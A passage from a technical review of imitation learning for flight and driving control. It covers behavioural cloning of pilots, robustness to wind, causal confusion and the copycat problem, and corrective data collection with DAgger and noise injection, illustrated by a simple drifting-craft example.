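- *Goal rules* set a target, such as the angle of the nose at a given height and distance from the runway.
- *Effects rules* predict what a control does, for instance how fast the nose rises at a given elevator setting.

About five times a second, the controller subtracts the current nose angle from the target to find the rate at which the nose should move. It looks up the elevator setting whose predicted rate is closest to that. If a gust tips the nose down, the required rate changes and so does the elevator setting, even if no pilot ever encountered that combination of height and nose angle.

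For take-off, GRAIL produced 65 lines of code from one flight, compared with 221 lines from 30 flights for the older method. The difference in data was smaller than the flight counts suggest, with 1,014 examples for GRAIL and 1,804 for the older method, because GRAIL sampled the flight continuously and not just when a control moved. On the approach to landing, GRAIL produced 680 lines instead of 8,542, but its clone did not yet land as well as the older one. Bain and Sammut had some reason to expect more robustness to varied starting conditions, but wrote that this still needed evidence.

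The effects rules are a simple model of the dynamics in the recordings. If the elevator becomes five times as effective, GRAIL will still choose the old setting, and the nose will move five times as fast as intended.

### Correcting the last action

Camacho and Brazdil changed what the clone predicts. In their *incremental correction* model, one decision tree determines whether a control needs to change. If so, a second tree determines how far to move it from its present setting. The controller then waits for the effect before running the trees again.

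The data came from 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16, sampled ten times a second, and half of them were used for training. The target height, bank angle and final heading varied at random from turn to turn. A clone built with C4.5, a decision-tree learner, flew all 90 turns without crashing. On the held-out turns, its average height error was 34 feet, compared with 21 feet for the human pilot, but it held the climb rate and bank angle more steadily. A clone built with CART, another decision-tree learner, beat the pilot on all three measures, with an average height error of 14 feet.

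Another clone matched held-out recordings more closely than the C4.5 clone but flew less safely. It came from a program that expressed the size of each correction as a linear equation. Its typical error in that size was about 60% lower than the C4.5 clone's for the ailerons and a third lower for the elevator, yet it could not complete all 90 turns. Camacho and Brazdil attribute this mainly to the linear equations, which can extrapolate to very large control movements and make the aircraft unstable.

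The paper reports no wind in either the recordings or the tests, so the 90 successful turns are evidence of robustness to different targets only. Corrections relative to the last action should nevertheless help in a steady wind. Suppose the craft's controller starts from its previous action, subtracts a quarter of the current offset, and also subtracts half of the distance the craft moved in the last step:

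u(t) = u(t−1) − x(t)/4 − (x(t) − x(t−1))/2

If a wind of 1 metre per step sets in while the craft is on course, the offset reaches 1.25 metres and then shrinks to zero as the action settles at u = −1, which exactly cancels the wind. The rule u = −0.5x instead leaves the craft 2 metres off course indefinitely, because it produces a correction only while there is an offset. Control engineers call the accumulation of corrections *integral action*. It requires a record of the previous action but no wind sensor.

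### Steering towards a target

In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) built clones that learned both the pilots' goal settings and the control skill needed to reach them. The clones flew manoeuvres in turbulence in a realistic aircraft simulation. Isaac and Sammut could also reuse the learned manoeuvres on a flight path that included new ones. Performance improved when they compensated for the pilots' reaction times and habit of anticipating the next goal.

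In *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust* (2004), Šuc, Bratko and Sammut tested clones in turbulence that was absent from the clones' training data. The simulator modelled the PC-9, a two-seat training aircraft, using wind-tunnel and flight data. Pilots flew a circuit with four left turns, passing through eight square "windows" in the sky, each 200 feet wide, and then landed.

The clones used an *indirect controller*, which first works out the desired next state, then uses a model of the aircraft to find the action that brings it closest to that state, whereas a direct controller maps the current state straight to an action. Three example flights were enough to fit a linear model of the dynamics. On another flight, the model predicted roll and pitch one second ahead with an average error of about 0.4 degrees.

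The program learned simple rules for the desired roll and pitch. The further the next window is to the left, the more the aircraft should bank left, and the higher the window, the more the nose should rise. These rules give only the direction of each relationship, so the researchers generated 50 numerical versions at random. They also added common-sense constraints, such as keeping the wings level when the window is straight ahead. In still air, 27 of the 50 versions completed the circuit fully or partly. A partial success meant flying through at least five windows, missing the others by less than 100 feet, and landing.

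Ten clones that had fully succeeded went on to harder tests:

- In simulated turbulence, all ten completed the circuit fully or partly.
- On a new route in calm air, eight of the ten did so. The route included a climbing right turn, which no pilot had demonstrated, and a sharper left turn than any in the recordings.
- With the new route and turbulence together, the results were similar.

The clones had no wind sensor. Their inputs were the aircraft's roll, pitch and airspeed, the flap setting and the direction of the next window, and they used the position relative to the runway to choose the airspeed. The direction of the window probably matters most, because it changes when a gust pushes the aircraft sideways, and the clone turns accordingly. Even in a steady crosswind, an aircraft that always points at its target will reach it along a curved path, as long as it flies faster than the wind.

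The evidence for indirect controllers has some gaps. The researchers tested only clones that had already succeeded in still air, and used a lenient criterion for partial success. They compared their results with earlier direct clones on similar tasks but flew no direct clone in the same turbulence. The learned airspeed rule was tied to the original route, and people chose the quantities for which the program learned targets. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the robustness came from the indirect design and how much from supplying the direction of the next window.

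A large enough error in the dynamics model can make a controller unstable even when the model is qualitatively correct, though Šuc and colleagues say that errors in such models generally do little harm. For the craft, a model with g = 1 is qualitatively correct when the true gain is 5, but a controller that uses it to halve the offset will choose u = −0.5x, which is unstable at the true gain.

### Computing the states that wind can reach

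Arentz needed pilots to fly in turbulence because a human can demonstrate a recovery only by performing one. When the expert is a program, engineers can use it to compute the right action for any state without flying the aircraft into that state. Tagliabue, How and colleagues trained drones this way in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (2021).

In *model predictive control* (MPC), a planner uses a model at each step to find the best sequence of actions over a short period, carries out the first action and then plans again. This takes a lot of computation for a small drone, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planner.

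They chose a planner that allows for disturbances up to a stated size. It plans a path x̄ with actions ū as if there were no disturbance, and a feedback rule then pulls the drone back towards that path:

u = ū + K(x − x̄)

The matrix K determines how strongly the drone corrects each kind of deviation. Together, K and the limit on the disturbance define a *tube* around the path. If the model and the limit are correct, the drone can never leave this tube. The planner keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

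If the craft uses K = −½ and the wind pushes it at most 1 metre per step in either direction, an offset of 2 metres can become at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 metres at the next step, so the tube extends 2 metres on each side. A single demonstration in still air gives only the pair x = 0, u = 0. The method samples more states from the tube and calculates their actions from the feedback rule, for instance u = −1 at x = 2 and u = 1 at x = −2. Each extra pair requires only one multiplication and no new plan. The extra pairs rule out the policy "do nothing", which fitted the original recording perfectly.

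This is a practical way to cover the tube that Pfrommer and colleagues used in their analysis. In tests on a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, it needed fewer demonstrations than two common alternatives, DAgger and *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulated conditions at random while collecting demonstrations. It also coped better than both with disturbances that were absent from training. The researchers also trained a policy on a single simulated demonstration without wind, then used it to hover a real drone in wind from a leaf blower. The policy could sense the drone's position, velocity and tilt, but not the wind. In a 2023 paper, Tagliabue and How extended the method to more agile flight.

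The extra data helps the network copy the planner's rule but does not adapt that rule to the wind. In a steady wind of 1 metre per step, a perfect copy settles at the edge of the tube. At 1.5 metres per step, it settles 3 metres off course, outside the region the extra data covers. Assuming a larger disturbance would widen the tube, but the planner would then have to keep the craft further from obstacles and might find no path through a narrow gap. The guarantee also depends on the model, so a large change in the gain could make the feedback unstable.

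### One policy for a thousand quadrotors

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) set out to train a single policy that could fly almost any quadrotor without retraining. They simulated 1,000 quadrotors with different physical properties and trained a separate expert for each by reinforcement learning. They then trained one student policy to imitate all the experts.

The student is a neural network with memory and only 2,084 parameters. It receives the drone's position, orientation and speeds, along with its own previous motor commands. Its inputs don't identify the quadrotor or include wind measurements, so it has to infer what it needs from how the drone responds.

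Two versions of the craft, with gains of 1 and 9, show why the memory matters. Each has an expert that halves any offset at each step, using the rules u = −0.5x and u = −0.056x respectively. A student without memory cannot tell the two craft apart. If both contribute equally to its training, minimising the squared error produces the average rule, about u = −0.28x. On the first craft, this rule works, removing 28% of an offset at each step. On the second, it multiplies the offset by −1.5, so the craft overshoots further each time. Every demonstration was correct for the craft that made it, and adding more would not help.

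In still air, a student with memory can distinguish the two craft after one movement. If u = −0.1 moves the craft by 0.1 metres, the gain is 1, and if it moves the craft by 0.9 metres, the gain is 9. The student can then use the corresponding expert's rule.

The researchers flew the student on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The drones differed in their motors, flight computers and propellers, and some had flexible frames. The policy adapted within milliseconds, without further training. The tests included indoor and outdoor flights, wind, propeller changes and pushes by hand. In terms of the craft, different propellers change the gain g and wind adds a push w, so the tests covered both kinds of change.

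RAPTOR is good evidence that imitation can produce a policy that tolerates changed dynamics, but it relied on conditions that most imitation projects lack. The demonstrations came from 1,000 experts, each trained on a drone with its own dynamics, so they showed how the right action changes from one drone to another. Recordings of a single pilot in a single aircraft do not contain this information, and giving the policy a memory would not supply it. Producing the experts also required a simulator, a reward function and 1,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, which people often choose cloning to avoid.

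The result is also limited to quadrotors, since all ten drones were of that type, and a policy can learn to identify only the kinds of difference that affected its training. A drone that loses a propeller in flight, for example, may need actions that none of the experts used. Even on a drone like those in training, the policy needs enough time to observe how the drone responds before an error becomes serious.

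### Further learning after imitation

Another option is to train a policy by imitation first and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Xing and colleagues (2024) did this for drone racing in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Imitation for Vision-Based Agile Flight*. They first used reinforcement learning to train an expert that had access to the drone's exact state. They then trained a student that had only visual information to imitate the expert, and improved the student with further reinforcement learning.

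The last stage matters because the student and the expert get different inputs. An expert that is given its exact position can take a turn at a speed that is unsafe for a student that has to estimate its position from camera images. Practice with the camera lets the student find actions that suit its own input and exposes it to the results of its own errors. The final policy was faster and more robust than policies trained by imitation alone, and it flew a real drone around a race course. Reinforcement learning from scratch failed in some of the same settings, so the imitation stage was useful too.

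This study, however, used sudden jumps in position to represent gusts. A jump tests whether the policy can recover from an unfamiliar place, but it doesn't change the dynamics. The craft's halving rule reduces a 2-metre jump to 2 millimetres in ten steps, but it never removes the offset that a steady wind causes. Good recovery from jumps is therefore evidence against compounding error, but much weaker evidence that the policy can fly in wind.

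In a 2026 experiment in real wind, continual learning reduced a drone's tracking error from 52 to 12 centimetres. The policy kept learning from new data while in use, so the wind was part of its training, and the improvement does not show that the original policy tolerated wind. The original policy still had to keep the drone flying well enough to collect the data. An error of 52 centimetres may be harmless over an open field, but between trees the drone might crash before it had learned anything.

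## Policies that copy the wrong cause of an action

In 1992, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues built autopilots by cloning the behaviour of pilots from recordings. One learned rule set full thrust whenever the airspeed exceeded 127 knots. The rule fitted the recordings because full thrust makes an aircraft fly fast, but the high speed was a result of the pilots' decision to open the throttle, not the reason for it.

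Fresh recordings of the same pilots would confirm the rule, since thrust would produce speed in those flights too. The mistake matters once the rule controls the throttle. If a heavier load holds the aircraft to 120 knots even at full thrust, the rule will no longer set full thrust, and the aircraft may slow down further. Researchers use the term *causal confusion* for cases where a policy predicts the expert's action from something that accompanies the action without causing it.

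### More information, worse driving

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule matches the driver in every recorded frame of braking except the first, when the light is still off. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network never starts braking. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake for things like a pedestrian in the road.

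"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested the idea on a simulated car that has to climb a hill (MountainCar), a hopping robot and three Atari games. For each task, it compared two policies with identical networks, trained on the same demonstrations. One could see the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen, and the other could not. Both had almost no error on held-out expert data. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies that could not see the previous action approached the expert's score. The policies that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower held-out loss but played worse.

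De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 instead of 0.99. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the number of collisions varied widely.

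Statistics on the recordings may not show which inputs cause the expert's action. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action, which had no influence on it, shared 0.65 bits. A standard causal test first accounts for the previous state and action. After that step, all three inputs shared almost no information with the expert's action, so the test would have ruled out all of them as causes.

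De Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off, then run it with different subsets and use the total reward from each run to estimate which inputs help. This method identified the true causes within tens of runs on MountainCar and the hopping robot. It works best when each input is either a cause or irrelevant, and scores fell when the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs together.

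Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, present a later method that needs neither rewards nor further help from the expert. It determines which inputs to hide by choosing the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influenced the expert. They applied it to two simple simulated control tasks.

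### Repeating the last action

Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, making ten decisions a second. The driver changes action only once in 600 decisions. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver on all the others, but when it controls the car, it keeps repeating its own decision to wait and never starts driving.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs. Two successive camera images may be enough to infer that action.

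One study trained policies on pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then measured how accurately a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. The cloned policies were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks. The prediction error was about 3 times lower for the clone than for the expert with a two-legged runner, and nearly 40 times lower with a humanoid. This alone does not prove that the clones copied their past actions, because a clone may also be predictable if it averages out random variation in the expert's actions. However, the tasks with the largest increases in predictability also tended to have the worst performance. Some runners never started to move, and a walking figure fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement.

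Hiding the past entirely would remove useful information. A single image does not show how fast the car ahead is moving, and the flight rule that gradually cancelled a steady wind needed its own previous action. Wen and colleagues instead train the policy alongside a second network, which is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation. The second network is also given the correct current action, so the policy has to remove only the information about the past that the current action does not contain. The method uses only recordings, and they report significant improvements across their tasks.

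### A stopped car that stays stopped

A policy can copy the wrong cause of an action even if it doesn't see past images or actions. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes a driving policy that received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the training recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary the next moment, so a speed of zero predicted no acceleration. The trained policy sometimes stopped and never set off again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

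Ten times as much data made driving worse in some conditions. The table shows results for driving on streets without traffic, in the training town and in a new one.

| Town and weather | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New weather only | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town only | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
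| Both new | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

Timeouts include any run that took too long, but the researchers also counted runs in which the car stood still without using the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds. The share of these runs also rose with the amount of data. In a new town with new weather, the policy trained on more data crossed 78% of traffic lights on red, compared with 64% for the policy trained on less, so greater obedience at lights does not explain the timeouts.

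Codevilla and colleagues explain that common situations accumulate faster than varied ones as a dataset grows, which strengthens the misleading association. The results in the new town under familiar weather do not fully fit this explanation, since success rose and timeouts fell. Chance in training also had a large effect. Of two policies that differed only in their random seed, one hit vehicles more often and the other stopped too much.

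The recordings included corrections, in which the researchers pushed the expert's steering off course at random and recorded how it recovered. These show how to return to the lane but not how to restart after an unnecessary stop. The researchers also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely less on the speed input. For networks trained on 10 hours of data and tested in a new town with new weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still failed to restart.

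### Shortcuts in large robot models

Vision-language-action models are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reviews evidence that they can also rely on the wrong inputs. If the training data lacks variety or consists of disconnected collections, a policy can recognise the task from the room, the robot's body or the camera position. Studies of the networks' internals found that the instruction has little influence when the scene already determines what the robot will do.

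If every kitchen recording showed a robot opening a drawer, the policy could ignore the instruction in kitchens, and a thousand more drawer recordings would not change that. A few recordings of the robot wiping the counter in the same kitchens might, because the policy would then need the instruction to choose between the two tasks. *When Listening Becomes Easier* argues more generally that more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation.

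In the kitchen, the association comes from how people collected the data, whereas the stopped car causes the misleading speed reading by stopping. The robot can fail at its first movement if someone asks it to wipe the counter. Removing an input can help here too, but other tasks may need that input, so one method, AC-VLA, hides the wrist camera's images only while the gripper is closed.

### Three regimes

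Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that such failures are not causal in origin when the policy can see everything that influenced the expert. In that case, they argue, ordinary cloning will recover the expert's policy if the data are varied and plentiful enough and the policy class contains that policy. For example, the brake-light rule is wrong in the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, so a policy trained until it makes no errors has to learn to respond to the pedestrian. On this view, the failures come from limited data or a limited policy class, and the remaining errors concentrate where the policy relies on an input that its own actions will change.

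With 25 recordings per task, plain cloning nearly matched the expert on most standard benchmarks. On Walker2d, it averaged 5,349 points compared with the expert's 5,496. With the previous action added as an input, it averaged 4,451, but the spread was about 1,500 points, so the drop may be due to chance. Cloning also reportedly gave reasonable results when earlier experiments in which it had done badly were repeated with stronger optimisation and different networks.

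Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- **Easy:** the policy class contains the expert's policy. A large enough network and more data are sufficient.
- **Goldilocks:** the class does not contain the expert's policy, but the expert visits, at least occasionally, every state the learner will reach. Recordings and a simulator can be sufficient.
- **Hard:** the class does not contain the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. The learner has to question the expert about those states.

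ALICE is a family of methods for the Goldilocks regime. One version runs the learner in a simulator and gives more weight to recorded states that the learner visits more often than the expert did. At the traffic light, the expert is stationary in front of a green light for one decision in 600, while the copycat policy is there for 300 of 600. The method counts that one recorded decision 300 times, which raises the copycat's training error from 1 in 600 to one half. The retrained car moves off and visits different states, so the method reweights and retrains again. It cannot help if the expert never stood at a green light, because there is no recorded decision to reweight.

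Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit a state, and let μ be the recoverability parameter. Plain cloning then falls short of the expert by at most the smaller of μCHε and H²ε. With exact weights, this version of ALICE falls short by at most μHε, where ε is now the weighted error. That error may stay large if the policy class is limited. The support for ALICE is also mainly theoretical, since cloning did too well on the benchmarks to leave room for a clear improvement.

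In the easy regime, more data reliably fixes the problem only if the data is varied enough. For example, if every recording shows the craft holding its course in still air, no amount of data will rule out the policy "do nothing".

### When only the expert feels the wind

Spencer and colleagues accept the causal diagnosis when something hidden from the learner influences the expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case. A learner that cannot see what the expert saw may infer it from the expert's actions, and then wrongly treat its own actions as evidence of the same kind.

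Suppose a steady wind is equally likely to come from the left or the right. The expert feels the wind and steers into it 90% of the time. The learner does not observe the wind, but it does observe past actions and whether the craft held its course. The craft holds its course with probability 0.7 after steering into the wind and 0.3 after steering the other way.

In a recording, an expert who steers left gives good evidence of wind from the left, raising its probability from 50% to 90%. Now the learner acts for itself in a wind from the right. With nothing to go on, it happens to steer left, and the craft drifts. If it treats its own action as the expert's, the odds of wind from the left are

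(0.9 × 0.3) : (0.1 × 0.7) = 27 : 7,

or about 79%. But its action was a guess and contains no information about the wind. Only the drift counts as evidence, so the correct odds are 0.3 : 0.7, or 30%. The mistaken learner steers left again with probability 74%, compared with 34% for a learner that reasons correctly. If it steers left and drifts three times in a row, it becomes 98% sure that the wind is from the left, when the correct figure is 7%.

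Write θ for the hidden condition, a for the action and o for what the learner sees afterwards. The two calculations are:

- For an expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- For the learner's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the learner chose without knowing θ, so the factor P(a | θ) disappears.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert chooses the best one 60% of the time. A learner that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds. The corrected learner came to favour the best machine in all three of its runs.

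More recordings do not remove this bias, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and observations. If the learner steers left where the recorded expert steered right, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with a left turn does not help, because the wind in that flight was probably different. The researchers' solution is to have an expert who knows the hidden condition give the correct action during the learner's own runs. Learning from recordings alone would require assumptions about what is hidden, and the researchers describe how to do this in general as an open problem.

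The bias may be negligible if the learner's observations are informative enough. If drift indicated the wind direction with 99% reliability, a single drift would reduce the mistaken learner's 90% confidence that the wind is from the left to about 8%. A wind sensor would remove the bias.

### How much compounding error explains

Compounding error accounts well for the cost of the copycat's mistake at the traffic light. The policy is wrong in one of the expert's states, at decision 301 of 600, with 300 decisions left, including that one. The step-by-step form of the quadratic bound therefore allows an extra cost of 300, which is exactly the cost of standing still for the rest of the run. But the bound does not explain why the mistake falls on the one decision that matters. It falls there because the policy relied on the previous action, which was a good guide everywhere else.

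In the wind example, even a perfect fit to the recordings leads to the wrong behaviour. After an expert steers left and drifts, the next recorded action is left 74% of the time, exactly as the mistaken learner predicts. The learner that reasons correctly about its own actions predicts 34%, so it would do worse on held-out recordings. Selecting by held-out loss would therefore favour the policy that flies worse, even though the winds are the same as in the recordings.

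## Training on the states the learner will reach

A careful driver stays near the middle of the road, so a recording of the drive contains almost no examples of steering back from the edge. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from camera images, and he generated the missing examples in software. Later methods obtain them by letting the learner make its own mistakes or by disturbing the expert.

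### Shifted camera images

Pomerleau first trained the network in *ALVINN* on simulated pictures of roads. Pomerleau (1991) reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network drove poorly where real roads differed from these pictures. For example, a network trained on gentle curves became unreliable on a sharp one.

Pomerleau then switched to real images from a human's drive. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which software made 14 more images from each camera image, showing the road as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. A simple steering model gave each new image the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the driver was already heading for, a fixed distance ahead. If that point is 20 metres away, an image that shows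 the road from one metre further right gets a direction about 3 degrees further left.

After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour. It drove for up to half a mile at a time on routes including a dirt road, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway. Pomerleau reports no run without the shifted images, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

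Even with the shifted images, the network relied on the wrong cue. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, it learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When it drove the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. Shifting an image moves the ditch and the road together, so the ditch remained a reliable cue in every shifted copy.

### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, finds the missing states by running the learner. Ross and colleagues define it as a loop:

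1. The expert performs the task, and the recordings train a first policy.
2. The current policy runs, and the expert gives the right action for every state it reaches.
3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.
4. After N rounds of steps 2 and 3, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also choose some of the actions in the early rounds. Otherwise the first policies may fill the data with states that a better policy would never visit.

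In the lane example, one round is enough. Learner B drifts 1.16 metres from the centre, and the expert labels each offset x along the way with the action −x/2. Fitting a straight line to these pairs recovers the expert's rule exactly.

### Why one of the policies must do well

The argument for DAgger comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a series of choices and receive a loss after each. Let ℓ_i(π) be the average loss of policy π on the states that the i-th policy, π̂_i, reached. The loss must be at least as large as the rate of wrong actions. In each round, DAgger picks the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far, a rule called "follow the leader".

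The *regret* of such a rule is the difference between its average loss and the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. If the loss function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, the regret of follow the leader shrinks towards zero. Hence

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π̂_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N,

where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy on the data from all N rounds, and γ_N is a regret term that falls roughly as 1/N.

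Each term on the left is a policy's loss on the states that it reached itself. The smallest of these terms cannot exceed their average, so at least one policy has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N in its own closed loop. Ross and colleagues' recoverability bound needs exactly this quantity. With μ for the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over,

J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ μH(ε_N + γ_N).

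After about μH rounds, μHγ_N is at most a constant. The remaining term, μHε_N, grows linearly with H as long as μ and ε_N do not grow.

This proves that some policy in the series is good, but the last one may not be. The number of rounds is also large, even though the calculation assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the general proof needs the number of rounds to grow with μ²H². Neural networks don't usually satisfy the convexity condition, although the linear controllers in the early experiments did. ε_N can also remain large if no policy in the class can match the expert's corrections.

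### A racing game and a platform game

Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with plain cloning and with SMILe, an earlier iterative method that produces a random mixture of policies. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller imitated a human player, steering a kart from a small image of the screen. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

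Cloning did not improve with more training laps because the human's laps were nearly all alike. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position missing from the recordings, and more recordings did not help. The policy trained with DAgger reached such positions in its own runs and learned to get out of them. It travelled an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. This rose to 3,030 when the expert took half of the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, perhaps because Mario then spent less time stuck during data collection.

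The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the policy read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess as an input. DAgger got 85.5% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training, where the input was the correct previous letter. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stays the same.

### Flights through a forest

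In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues used DAgger to fly a small quadrotor between trees. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed and height, and a linear controller set its sideways speed from features of the camera image. Human pilots tend to avoid trees early, so their recordings contain few sharp turns close to a trunk. The learner was less accurate than the pilots and often needed to make such turns.

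In an indoor arena with artificial trees, the pilot had to intervene less after each round of training and not at all after the third. The outdoor tests also used three rounds.

| | Sparse park | Dense wood |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 1 per 12 × 12 m | 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Distance per failure, all causes | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| Distance per failure, excluding foliage and obstacles outside the camera's view | about 120 m | about 120 m |
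| Human pilot, all causes | over 220 m without a failure | about 80 m |

The drone in the wood had a better camera, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of tree density. The final test flights covered 800 metres in the park and 400 in the wood, so at these rates there were only about 16 and 10 failures. In the wood, the second policy was slightly worse than the first and the third was much better, which is consistent with the no-regret argument.

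In the park, 29% of failures happened because the obstacle was outside the camera's narrow view. Typically, the drone turned away from one tree, saw another, turned back and hit the first one sideways. More labels could not fully solve this, because the first tree was no longer in the image and the controller had no memory of it. *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* (2014) describes a successor system that kept a map of recent obstacles that faded over time, and planned its path. With that system, the narrow view was the least common cause of failure.

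Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues do not report the wind during their flights, so their results cannot show whether the policy tolerated it. The 2014 paper lists sudden strong wind among the remaining challenges. In *Robust Monocular Flight in Cluttered Outdoor Environments*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) warn that wind can be fatal to a small drone flying close to obstacles. They fitted a linear model of the drone's motion and used its prediction errors to estimate the wind, so the controller could adjust its commands. This deals with the changed dynamics directly, whereas DAgger would need a pilot to label flights in many winds.

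### Corrections from a person

In DAgger the pilot moves a joystick while the learner flies the drone. Ross and colleagues found this hard to do well in the forest. The pilot could easily tell whether to go left or right but not how far, because the drone did not respond to the joystick. As a result, the pilot often commanded too sharp a turn. The labels improved when a line on the screen showed roughly where the command would take the drone. The pilot also reacted late to the drone's unexpected turns, so the researchers replayed the video at a third of its normal speed and let the pilot label it afterwards.

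Early policies are also dangerous to run. A real drone may not survive its first crash, unlike a simulated kart, which can fall off a track hundreds of times. The pilot could therefore take over or force an emergency landing. These interventions prevented DAgger from collecting some of the states it is supposed to collect, although the researchers note that the guarantee still holds if some policy can stay within the safe region.

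Even a correct label may be of little use if it comes too late. A drone flying at 1.5 metres per second and taking ten commands per second has time for about six commands before it reaches a trunk one metre ahead. If no turn can avoid the trunk by then, the learner needs labels from earlier in the run. A human expert may also drive well without knowing how to get out of a skid. *Deep AutoRally*, a study of high-speed driving, found that DAgger improved performance when the expert was a planning program and the task had a clear objective. For complex tasks with a human expert, it favoured ordinary recordings of the expert.

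Human-takeover variants collect data mainly from the pilot's interventions. In HG-DAgger, for instance, the learner acts until the person decides to take control, and training uses the person's actions while in control. Taking over can prevent a crash, and it makes the aircraft respond to the pilot again, so the pilot can more easily judge how far to turn.

The drawback is that the data depends on when the person intervenes. Suppose a driver supervises learner B and takes over once the car is 50 centimetres off centre. By then the car has drifted for 42 steps, none of which produces a label. The driver then halves the offset at each step, so the recording shows corrections at about 50, 25 and 12 centimetres. In this simple system, these are enough to teach the rule, because the car returns through the same offsets it drifted through. But a robot that has knocked over a cup recovers by a different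 route, so a recording of the cleanup does not show how to avoid the spill.

### Disturbing the expert

Adding noise to the expert's actions during recording produces examples of corrections without running an unreliable policy. In the lane example, if a device adds a random shift of up to 10 centimetres to each of the expert's steering actions, the car wanders up to 20 centimetres from the centre, and the recordings show the expert steering back. Arentz's turbulence training did something similar for simulated aircraft.

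DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, shapes this noise to resemble the learner's own errors and updates it over several rounds. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, studies a simpler method that uses noise of a fixed size and a single round of recording.

The recorded action has to be the one the expert intended, because recording the noisy action would add errors to the labels. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, large noise improved the policy when the labels were clean but ruined it when the labels were noisy.

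Some recordings should also contain no noise. Suppose an expert moves the state to zero in one step and keeps it there. If noise acts on many coordinates at once, the state is almost always some distance from zero. A learner could then match every noisy recording and still act wrongly at zero, where the undisturbed expert spends nearly all its time. A single recording without noise would reveal the mistake.

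Zhang and colleagues prove that a half-and-half mixture prevents exponential growth under these conditions:

- The expert keeps the closed loop incrementally stable, although the machine may be unstable without control.
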